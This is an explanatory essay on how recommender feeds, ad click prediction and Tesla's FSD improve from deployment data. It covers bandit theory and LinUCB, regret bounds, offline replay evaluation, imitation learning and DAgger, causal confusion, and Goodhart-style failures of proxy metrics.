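# What recommender systems and self-driving fleets show about learning from deployment

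## What learning from deployment means in feeds, advertising and cars

Learning from deployment means improving a system with data from its own use. A shopkeeper who reorders whatever sold out last week does a crude version of this. Recommender systems, the software behind news feeds, video apps and online advertising, do it with billions of clicks, and since about 2015 Tesla and other companies have done it with recordings from cars on the road. The term covers both automatic updates and updates that engineers make after studying the data. People often blur the two when they say that an algorithm or a fleet "learns".

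### What a recommender does on each visit

A recommender chooses a few items to show each person from far more than anyone could look through. Twitter (now X) described how its recommender worked in 2023. When a user opened the "For You" feed, the software first drew about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions, on average half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated the probabilities of ten kinds of engagement with each candidate. Engagement is the industry's term for what users do on a platform, such as clicking, viewing, replying, sharing and returning. The software ranked the candidates by these estimates, applied filters and rules that kept the feed varied, mixed in advertisements and sent the result to the user's phone. The process took under a second and a half on average and ran about 5 billion times a day.

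X published the code of a newer version on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. In its description X lists fifteen reactions that one model predicts, among them liking a post, replying, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A post with a 20% chance of a like, 0.5% of a reply and 0.2% of a block scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15, so it ranks lower even though users are twice as likely to like it. The system estimates the probabilities from users' behaviour, but the company chooses the weights according to which behaviour it wants more of.

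Such a score is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it really wants. Watch time is a common example. If a person watches a video to the end because it made them angry, the log records the same number of minutes as if they had loved it.

The last step of a visit is to log it. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, builds its log. One stream holds users' actions, such as clicks and likes. Another holds the features, which are the data the system had about the user and the item when it chose what to show. A program matches the two by a key unique to each request and writes out a training example. A shopper may buy something days after seeing it, so the program keeps older features on disk to match with late purchases. Ignored items vastly outnumber clicked ones, so the engineers train on only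 a sample of the ignored items and then correct the predicted odds, which would otherwise be too high.

Search advertising follows the same steps. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) explains that Google matches ads to a query by keywords that advertisers choose, then runs an auction to decide which ads appear, in what order and at what price. The paper notes that the search engine earns nothing from an ad until a user clicks it, so the auction needs an estimate of the probability of a click as well as the advertisers' bids. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a search for "yarn for sale", where one site's ad might have a 15.3% chance of a click and another's 10.4%. If the first advertiser bids $1.00 and the second $1.20, the first ad is worth 15.3 cents per showing and the second about 12.5 cents, though real auctions price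 clicks in a more complicated way. A wrong estimate costs money immediately, which partly explains why advertising systems learned from clicks so early.

### What driving software does

Driving software turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. The main example here is FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, formerly called FSD Beta. InsideEVs wrote that the new name appears to be an attempt to make plain that a person still has to supervise. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* explains that the car's computer uses cameras on all sides to build a model of the surroundings, runs neural networks on it and picks manoeuvres toward the destination. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* requires a fully attentive driver who can take over at any moment, and lists narrow roads with oncoming cars and construction zones as places where that may happen.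 A takeover is called an intervention, as when the car heads for a coned-off lane and the driver brakes. TechSpot explains that FSD is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale, in which the driver is always responsible, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs Level 4 cars without a human driver in mapped areas.

Engineers have built driving software in two ways. Alex Kendall, who runs the British driving-software company Wayve, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the classical approach of 2017 split driving into perception, planning, mapping and control and largely hand-engineered each part. An end-to-end system uses one neural network instead. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that training then adjusts the whole network together,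 from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Training on fleet recordings therefore changes the system's behaviour directly, whereas a programmer who sees from a recording what went wrong with a hand-written planner still has to write the fix.

The usual method is imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce recorded human behaviour. If drivers in the recordings avoid a puddle by briefly moving into an empty oncoming lane, the network will tend to do the same, and Elluswamy considers this a way for cars to learn human values. Engineers can check the result with open-loop or closed-loop evaluation. Open-loop evaluation compares the model's predicted path with the human driver's, without letting the model drive. On a recorded bend, the prediction might run 30 centimetres wide of the driver's line. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, usually in simulation, so the same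 error would put the car in a new position, from which it must recover or drift further.

### Three loops

Feed and advertising models can update themselves based on whether users click. Engineers decide in advance what counts as a success and how often to release new parameters, but no one approves individual updates. At ByteDance, training continues on live data after launch. Liu and colleagues send the parameters for recently active users and videos to the machines that serve the feed every few minutes, because a person interested in one topic may want another a minute later. They send other parameters, which change slowly, less often. Google's ad model also trains on logged examples in chronological order and continues as new ones arrive. Anil and colleagues score each prediction before the model trains on its outcome, so the new data also serves as a continuous test. Update schedules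 can differ widely within one product. In 2023 Twitter trained its main ranking network continuously and refreshed its map of user communities every three weeks, but it had not retrained one model, which ranked posts from followed accounts, in several years.

A self-updating model gets feedback only on what it showed, a difficulty that ordinary training does not have. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats news selection as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, picks one option, observes only that option's payoff, and adjusts. If the program shows a teenager an article on iPods and he clicks, the payoff is 1, and the program raises its estimate for iPod articles and readers like him. The click doesn't show whether he would have clicked on an article about retirement plans.

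The remedy is exploration: choosing an option that does not look best at present, in order to learn its value. A simple rule gives one visitor in twenty a random article and everyone else the current favourite. Exploration has a price, and theorists measure it as regret, the payoff lost by comparison with always making the best choice. Over T visits,

R(T) = E[total payoff of the best choices] − E[total payoff of the choices made]

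where E stands for the expected value. If one article draws clicks from 5% of readers and another from 3%, a program that shows the weaker one to 200 visitors while it finds this out has a regret of 200 × 0.02, or 4 clicks.

People at a company propose changes, test them on users and decide from the results which to launch. In an A/B test, a randomised experiment, the company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares a metric between the groups. For example, half the visitors get larger pictures, and the team looks at whether they read more. A single test commonly takes days or weeks, plus preparation. Anil and colleagues mention many dozens of engineers working on one modelling task, with training runs that last from hours to weeks. Since small gains from many launches may overlap or fade, companies also measure the combined effect of many changes by keeping a holdout,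 a group of users who stay on an old version. If 1% of users spend a year on January's feed while everyone else receives forty changes, the gap between the two groups in December is the combined effect of all forty.

This loop often controls the automatic one. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran live experiments to choose how often their model should update itself.

A self-driving company trains its next release on recordings from its fleet, which capture human driving and moments when the software did badly. The company decides which recordings to keep, when to retrain and whether to ship. Engineers find a failure in the fleet, collect similar cases, retrain and send out the new software, a cycle they call a data engine. If cars brake for a plastic bag, for example, engineers search for more clips of bags. Some of the evidence comes from shadow mode, in which new software runs without controlling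 the car and engineers compare its choices with the driver's. The software might have braked where the driver carried on, for instance. The cycle is meant to reduce errors in the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause much of the remaining error, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Collecting a large volume of driving data is the easy part. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* describes billions of miles of training data, and Elluswamy the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which software selects the useful fraction. Musk said at a 2023 demonstration covered by InsideEVs that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Tesla's loop is also much slower than a feed's. Release notes that the app maker Tessie collects date FSD v14.3.3 to 17 May 2026 (Tessie, *Version 2026.14.6.6*, 2026)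 and v14.3.4 to 15 June (Tessie, *Version 2026.14.6.11*, 2026), about a month apart. But the two sets of notes open with identical items, so the dates are a better guide to how often software reaches cars than to how often Tesla retrains on fresh recordings.

### How the practice developed

Advertising systems learned from deployment before feeds and cars did. By 2013, McMahan and colleagues could call click prediction a well-studied problem, and Google's models had billions of coefficients and made billions of predictions a day. The best-known early work on feeds came from Yahoo in 2010, when Li and colleagues tested bandit methods, including their own algorithm, LinUCB, on visits to the Yahoo front page. Human editors still did much of the choosing. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a setting in which editors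 maintained a pool of articles that changed every hour, and some visitors saw articles picked from it at random. Over the same years, the large web companies built platforms that run many A/B tests at once, and testing proposed changes became routine.

In October 2015, Tesla had just switched on Autopilot, its automated steering and lane-change system, when a reporter asked its chief executive, Elon Musk, how it differed from what other car makers were building. "The whole Tesla fleet operates as a network," he replied. "When one car learns something, they all learn it." He added that each driver became an "expert trainer" for the system. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reported the remark and described the process. Tesla collected data from cars that used the new functions, trained its algorithms on that data, tested the result and put it into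 upcoming software, so the cars did not learn directly from one another on the road. The article also noted that Google's self-driving cars worked in a similar way.

For years after that, programmers still wrote the part of Tesla's software that controlled the car. According to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city-street driving with a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. Musk had promised it for the end of 2023, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) reported the first deliveries to customers in January 2024. Motorway driving followed at the end of September, according to Fortune (2025). The 2026 release notes also mention a stage of reinforcement learning, which adds training by reward to training by imitation.

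People now cite these histories in arguments about AI systems that would learn while in use. A language model typically trains before release and keeps the same parameters until its developer replaces it with a newly trained model. Some people expect that to change and expect large gains when it does, because a system with millions of users would meet more situations in a week than a person does in a lifetime, and whatever it learned in one place would be available everywhere. Musk's sentence expresses that hope. Feeds and fleets are the obvious places to check it, since they have run at large scale for years and have produced papers, experiments and accident reports. Other people cite the same systems as a warning, because a feed that learns from clicks may become very good at getting clicks.

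### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can use theory to work out how fast a learner should improve under certain assumptions, and how it will go wrong if it optimises a proxy, but the assumptions may not fit a given feed. For example, Li and colleagues' evaluation method assumes that visits are independent, which seems reasonable for different users on one day but less so for one user over a year.

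Engineers' accounts are the best source on how the loops work, since few outsiders can examine the systems. But companies choose what to publish, and a paper about a system that went into production is poor evidence of how many similar systems never did. McMahan and colleagues do list some promising ideas that failed to help.

Researchers can replay logged data in offline studies to measure how much more accurate a model becomes with ten times the examples. These studies are less reliable for predicting how users would have responded to items they were never shown, which is why Yahoo's random slice of traffic was so valuable. Randomised tests in live products avoid that limit and can establish cause and effect, but only for the metric measured and the weeks the test ran. Such a test can show that a change increased watch time, but finding out whether viewers are glad they watched more takes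 a different experiment that asks them or lets them choose.

Case records, such as recalls and announcements of changes to a platform's ranking, can prove that a failure happened and often show how people discovered it, but they don't show how common such failures are.

Crash and intervention records come closest to measuring what the public cares about in a car, but they are the hardest to interpret. Drivers choose when to switch the software on, so miles driven with and without it differ in road, weather and driver. Tesla advertises fewer collisions with FSD engaged. Its more technical *Article 39* compares driving within the same classes of road, but the company warns there that differences may remain even within a class, and that the comparisons should be read as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

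## What theory predicts about the returns

The questions here are how fast a learner's mistakes shrink as data accumulates and whether they shrink to zero. For feeds, the contextual bandit model gives fairly precise answers, and LinUCB, an algorithm for it, is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. Driving needs a different theory, because a car that imitates people has examples of the right action but few from the situations its own errors create.

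### How LinUCB chooses

The news problem needs only a little notation to become formal. On each visit the learner has, for every available article, a list of numbers x, the features, which describe the user and the article. The payoff of the article it shows is r, either 1 or 0. Li and colleagues assume that an article's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the features:

E[r] = x·θ

Each article has its own weights θ, which LinUCB estimates from two running records per article, a square table M and a list b. M starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b starts with zeros. Each visit has four steps.

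1. Estimate the weights of every article as θ̂ = M⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a pull toward zero that keeps the weights from swinging wildly while data are few.
2. Add a bonus for uncertainty, α√(xᵀM⁻¹x), to the estimated payoff x·θ̂. The bonus is large if few similar users have seen the article.
3. Show the article with the highest sum.
4. Update the records of that article only: M becomes M + xxᵀ, and b becomes b + r·x.

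The constant α sets how much weight LinUCB gives to uncertainty. If the linear model is right, then with α at about 2.4 the true payoff differs from the estimate by no more than the bonus at least 95% of the time. LinUCB therefore ranks articles by the highest payoff that is plausible given the data.

Suppose the only feature is a constant 1, so that the program knows nothing about the user, and α = 1. An article with c clicks in n showings then scores

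score = c/(n + 1) + 1/√(n + 1)

LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, which is its estimated click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. Article A has 50 clicks in 1,000 showings and scores 0.050 + 0.032 = 0.082. Article B has no clicks in 10 showings and scores 0 + 0.302 = 0.302, so LinUCB shows B. If B still gets no clicks, its score drops below A's once it has had 150 showings. The 140 additional showings would have earned about 7 clicks with A.

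Losing those 7 clicks protects against dropping a better article too early. If B's true click rate were 8%, it would still get no clicks in its first ten showings 43% of the time. A program that always showed the article with the higher click rate so far would then never try B again, and would lose 3 clicks in every 100 visits for as long as the two articles ran. The loss from trying B is also limited. A's bonus shrinks as A gets more showings, so B is occasionally shown again, but after about 400 showings without a click, B's bonus is smaller than A's click rate alone. If nobody ever clicks B, showing it loses about 20 clicks in total, however long the two articles run.

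Li and colleagues tuned α, which sets the size of the exploration bonus, on a day of Yahoo traffic. As α grew, the click rate during learning often rose and then fell, because the algorithm missed good articles when the bonus was too small and showed bad ones too often when it was too large.

### Why the gains shrink

For a fixed set of K articles and d features, Li and colleagues sketch an argument that total regret over T visits grows no faster than √(KdT), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per visit therefore falls as 1/√T, so a hundred times as much data cuts it about tenfold.

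The square root comes from sampling error. After an article has been shown n times, the uncertainty in its estimated click rate is proportional to 1/√n. If two articles' click rates differ by only about 1/√T, a learner may be unable to tell them apart over T visits and may keep showing the worse one. It then loses about 1/√T clicks per visit, or about √T in total.

The gain in clicks from more data shrinks quickly. Suppose that after its first 10,000 visits, a feed loses one click per 100 visits compared with the best choices. It would lose one per 1,000 at a million visits and one per 10,000 at 100 million. The first hundredfold increase in data recovers 0.9 clicks per 100 visits, and the next recovers 0.09. Cruder exploration slows this improvement. Li and colleagues mention a simpler algorithm, epoch-greedy, whose guaranteed bound on total loss over T visits is of order T^(2/3), so a hundred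 times the data cuts the bound on its average loss less than fivefold.

These bounds limit regret in the worst case and don't predict how any particular feed will perform. If one article is clearly better than the rest, learning can be faster, and in the version of the problem without user features, total regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. These bounds are separate from the exponents that engineers measure when they train models offline on more data.

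Regret also leaves out what a learner could gain from a richer kind of policy, because it compares the learner only with the best policy of the kind it can represent. A program that ignores who is reading can at most find the most popular article. In the Yahoo data, Li and colleagues calculated that a policy of that kind, chosen with hindsight, would have had 1.615 times the click rate of random selection. They also measured how each learner's click rate changed when it received only a fraction of the data.

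| Learner | 1% of data | 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user features (UCB) | 1.354 | 1.541 | 1.582 | 1.594 |
| LinUCB, separate weights per article | 1.382 | 1.655 | 1.719 | 1.795 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared between articles | 1.482 | 1.675 | 1.691 | 1.730 |

Each figure is the click rate on the traffic where the site would use what it had learned, divided by the click rate under random selection.

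The learner without user features had almost reached its ceiling with the full week of data. The last tenfold increase in data raised its click rate from 1.541 to 1.594, and unlimited further visits could have added only about 0.02 more. LinUCB, which also used five numbers describing each user's tastes, reached 1.795 on the same data, 12.5% above the simplest baseline. The clicks therefore still held useful information after the first learner levelled off, though collecting more of them would not have revealed it.

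The version with shared weights did best when data were scarce, because a click on one political article raised its estimates for other political articles. It fell behind the version with separate weights once each article had plenty of clicks. The comparison used one run per learner over one week in May 2009, so small differences between cells may mean little.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

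A log of randomly picked articles, such as Yahoo's, can replace some tests on live users. In the replay method, a program goes through the log visit by visit and works out which article the new policy would have shown. If the site showed that same article, the program records whether the user clicked and lets the policy learn from the result. Otherwise it skips the visit.

When there are K articles to choose from, replay keeps about one visit in K. Yahoo's log for ten days in November 2009 held about 40 million visits and offered about 20 articles at any moment, which leaves roughly 2 million visits. For a fixed policy with click rate g and a log of L visits, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* proves that the error is of order √(Kg/L), so halving the error takes a log four times as long. The paper also compared replay with live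 results and found that the click rates were very close on each day.

The guarantee is weaker for policies that learn as they go. In the paper's extreme example, an algorithm uses the first visitor to choose permanently between an article that everyone clicks and one that nobody clicks. Its average payoff is 0.5, but any single replay returns 0 or 1, however long the log. Estimates for the practical algorithms tested in the paper were much more stable. Over 100 replays on random halves of the data, LinUCB's estimated click rate varied by a little over 1%.

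Purely random traffic is expensive, and most logs come from a system that favours some items. Statisticians handle this with inverse propensity weighting. If the old system showed an item with a known probability p, the evaluator divides its payoff by p:

estimate = (1/L) × Σ (r/p over the visits where old and new policy agree)

Suppose the old system showed article X on a random 1% of visits, and the new policy would always show it. In 10,000 logged visits, X appeared about 100 times. If it drew 5 clicks, each counts as 100, and the estimate is 500/10,000, or 5%. Ordinary luck could easily have produced 3 or 7 clicks, giving an estimate of 3% or 7%. If the old system had shown X on half of all visits, equally ordinary luck would have moved the estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points. If the old system never showed X, the log holds no evidence about it.

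The further a new policy departs from the old one, the fewer logged visits can be used to estimate its performance, and the noisier the estimate gets. This problem is much worse for feeds than for news modules because feeds rank posts. Ten posts drawn in order from 1,500 candidates give more than 10³¹ possible rankings, so hardly any logged visit will match a new ranking exactly. Evaluators then have to add assumptions, for instance that a click on one post doesn't depend on the posts around it. A company can learn about small changes to its feed from old logs, but it has to test a very different feed on users.

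### When the world changes

The √T bound applies to a fixed set of articles with fixed click rates. On a news site both keep changing, and LinUCB has to test each new article. In the example above, it loses about 7.5 clicks on a new dud that starts with no showings before it goes back to A. If editors add one such dud every hour, a site with 1,000 visits an hour and a 5% click rate loses 7.5 of its 50 hourly clicks, or 15%, and it will lose the same share next year. A site with 100,000 visits an hour and the same click rate loses 0.15%.

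The average loss therefore stops falling at a level that depends on traffic and on how fast the world changes. This gives large platforms a lasting advantage over small ones, but additional traffic helps less as a platform grows. The example site gains less than 0.15% in clicks per visit when its traffic rises from 100,000 visits an hour to 10 million.

A learner at that level still benefits from new data. If engineers froze it at noon, by evening it would be ranking articles it had never seen. Yahoo's live system re-estimated click rates every five minutes for this reason. The value of continued learning is the difference in performance between the live system and a frozen copy. This difference can be large even when the live system's own performance stays flat for years, so it can't be measured from that performance alone.

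### Errors that compound in driving

An imitation learner has no need to explore in the bandit's sense, since the recording shows what the human did. Its trouble is the drift that closed-loop evaluation exposes: few recorded drivers were ever in the position that a small steering error creates, so the software is more likely to err again there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound. If the software errs with probability ε at each step along the human's route, then over T steps its expected extra mistakes can reach

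T²ε

The bound has a second T because an error early in the drive can spoil every step after it. Suppose software makes five decisions a second, or 300 a minute, and errs once in 10,000. If errors didn't compound, it would make 0.03 mistakes a minute on average, whereas the bound allows 9. Over ten minutes, the numbers are 0.3 and 900. Mistakes do grow this fast in some artificial problems, but they usually grow more slowly on a road with wide lanes and drivers who make room for each other.

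Because the bound grows with the square of the distance driven, the software must cut ε to a quarter to drive twice as far under the same bound. If, for illustration, ε fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, that would take sixteen times as many recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert drives first, and engineers train a model on the recording. Then the model drives, while the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. The extra cost, compared with the expert's, is then at most about

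uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best policy in the model class over all the situations visited in training, so a model class that is too simple again sets a ceiling. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a slight drift in an empty lane it is small. For a mistake with no way back it can be as large as T, and the bound is then quadratic again.

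Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A model trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because they were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the model almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a model trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and its recordings had no example of getting unstuck.

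Steering is even harder than these bounds suggest, because a predicted angle never exactly matches the human's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for smooth, simple controllers, the error while driving can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This is true of any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. In a simulated system they built to be difficult, applying no control ended up better than every learned controller.

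They also found that controllers can avoid this result by committing to several actions at a time, or by choosing at random among plausible actions in a way that depends on the situation. Plain imitation can avoid it too, if the expert's recordings are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on the finding with the two remedies in its title. A fleet with many drivers, who drift and correct in different ways, probably supplies more variety than one careful expert. That benefit of scale would have little to do with the number of miles.

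### Learning the wrong cause

Imitators can also fit the recordings very well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to drive from a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and predicts the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until the car brakes.

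The paper cites another group's experiment in the video game GTA V that shows the effect. One model saw an overhead image, and an otherwise identical model also saw the car's recent path. The second model predicted held-out human driving better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions as the first. It also averaged nearly twice as many collisions, though that number varied widely between runs. Drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing, which the recent path reveals, so a model can easily score well by copying the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and considers it widespread. *GABRIL* (2025) still lists causal confusion as a common problem and proposes reducing it with data on where people look.

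More recordings of the same kind don't reliably help, because the light and the brake go together in all of them. In some of de Haan and colleagues' control tasks, a model given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match one that wasn't, and in others it never caught up. Open-loop evaluation also hides the fault. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes confused models as having low open-loop error but poor closed-loop performance. Letting the model act does help, as does asking an expert about chosen situations, because either can show whether the light or the pedestrian is the reason to brake. This is the best theoretical argument for learning from deployment in driving, because deployment yields a kind of data that watching people drive does not.

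### Are driver interventions DAgger labels?

A driver who takes over from FSD shows what to do in a situation the software got the car into, which is close to the data Ross and colleagues asked for. Shadow mode doesn't supply such data, because the software isn't driving and its errors can't compound.

Driver takeovers only partly resemble DAgger. In DAgger the expert labels every situation, while a driver labels only the moments after a takeover. During the rest of the drive, the software may have driven well, or the driver may have put up with its mistakes or not been looking. The label also comes late. If the car drifts toward a kerb for two seconds before the driver grabs the wheel, the recording shows how to steer away from a kerb, but engineers still have to work out what the software should have done two seconds earlier. Drivers also take over for many reasons other than correcting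 a mistake, such as impatience or a change of plan.

Takeovers also cut short the sequences that the theory requires in the data. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner would reach, and a responsible driver prevents those situations by taking over first. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take control for part of the time during data collection, but on a schedule fixed in advance, with a share that shrinks toward zero. Drivers instead step in where the software is weakest, so the worst situations are recorded least. DAgger also has a single expert, whereas a fleet has many drivers who would disagree about whether to yield, which sets a minimum error for any model that copies them all.

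Labels from takeovers also become scarcer as the software improves. If takeovers fall from one every 10 miles to one every 1,000, the fleet must drive 100 times as far to collect the same number. A growing fleet can make up for that for a while, and simulation can supply some of the missing situations, but each remaining error takes more miles to find than the one before.

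## What theory and simulation predict about wrong targets

The regret bounds in the previous section concern clicks. With enough data, a learner gets very good at choosing what people will click, including anything they later regret clicking. More logging doesn't close the gap between clicks and what users value, because that gap isn't a sampling error.

### Four ways a proxy fails

People often sum up the problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the saying doesn't distinguish.

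- Regressional: choosing items with high scores also selects for the error in the scores. The day's most-clicked headline probably owes some of its clicks to something other than the article, such as a striking photograph.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the goal in the range where people observed both, but optimisation moves outside that range. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Watch time may likewise track enjoyment at half an hour a day and mean something else at six hours.
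- Causal: someone acts on the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades has taught them nothing, and a video that starts by itself can add minutes of viewing that nobody chose.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the metric for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Creators who learn that a feed rewards replies can post mistakes that readers will want to correct.

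A feed is exposed to all four because it selects among posts, changes what people see and rewards the people who write them. In driving software, open-loop error is a proxy for good driving, and a network that copies the last action lowers this error but drives worse.

### A score of 3 that is worth 1.5

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let G be an item's true value, and let its proxy score be M = G + noise. Suppose that value and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1. An item that scores 3 may be excellent, or it may be ordinary with a lot of noise in its favour. Since value and noise vary equally, each accounts for half the score on average:

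E[G | M = m] = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) × m = 1/2 × 3 = 1.5

An item that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, so an item that scores 3 is still the better choice. The proxy is twice each item's expected value, but it ranks the items correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest Goodhart failure to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. The same effect makes the winners of A/B tests look better than they are. The correction matters more when some items are noisier than others. If an item's noise has variance 9, a score of 3 is worth only 0.3 on average, and the item should rank below a less noisy one that scored 2.

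Heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme errors, change the result much more. As a crude illustration, suppose that one item in 1,000 has noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and that nobody knows which. An item that scores 3 is still worth 1.5 on average, and one that scores 5 is worth 2.35. But an item that scores 6 is worth only 1.56, and one that scores 8 about 0.08, because almost every item that scores 8 is one of the noisy ones. A feed that picks a handful of posts out of hundreds of millions is choosing posts with extreme scores like these.

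El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error decides whether heavy optimisation is merely useless for the goal or actively harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to model training, in which an optimiser selects among possible parameter settings. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and value are independent. If both are normal, with covariance c, an item's average value is its score multiplied by

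(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c)

Their guarantee that the goal keeps rising with the proxy requires value to vary more than error. Otherwise the goal can fall as the proxy rises. For example, if value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their covariance c is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so an item that scores 3 is worth −0.75 on average. That would describe a feed where the tricks that attract clicks vary more than quality and usually accompany poor posts. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the goal falls toward zero as the proxy rises, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So the relationship between error and value can matter as much as how extreme they get.

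Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting human judgements. The reward models' errors looked light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues warn that later sources of reward may differ.

### What the proxy leaves out

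A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes but can put only some of them into the optimiser's objective. In its example, a recommender's designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

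Suppose that revenue and engagement quality, the two measured attributes, start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts attention evenly toward the measured attributes, the total rises until all four stand at 5, which gives 20, the highest total the limit allows. Because the proxy is still rising, the optimiser continues until the measured attributes reach about 7.1 and the others 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run, utility also rose, levelled off and fell, and every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy eventually left utility below its starting point.

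They prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually make the designer arbitrarily worse off, under certain assumptions:

- All the attributes compete under one shared limit.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions.
- At least one unmeasured attribute can fall very low.

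The attributes in the example above can't fall below zero, so the loss is modest. In a real feed, the loss depends heavily on how bad the neglected attribute can get. Diversity can't fall any further once a feed shows only one kind of post, but harm to a community may have no such limit.

Companies can change the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse that case. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility a small increase adds, relative to how much of the shared limit it uses up. At the start of the example, revenue is seven times as sensitive as well-being, so the designers were right to optimise it. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. A designer who keeps switching to the most sensitive attributes steadily increases utility, provided that the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for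 the designer to react. But the designer must then know how much people care about diversity and well-being at each moment, and companies used a proxy because those are hard to measure.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. If the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, though, even a short specification can improve on the present state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and recommends validating each one under the pressure it will face. For instance, a correlation between clicks and satisfaction in a chronological feed is weak evidence that the two will stay correlated in a feed that ranks by clicks.

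### Users with two minds

Companies usually infer what people value from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this inference can fail even if a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty crisp bowl and refills it, though the guest who emptied it hoped someone would take it away.

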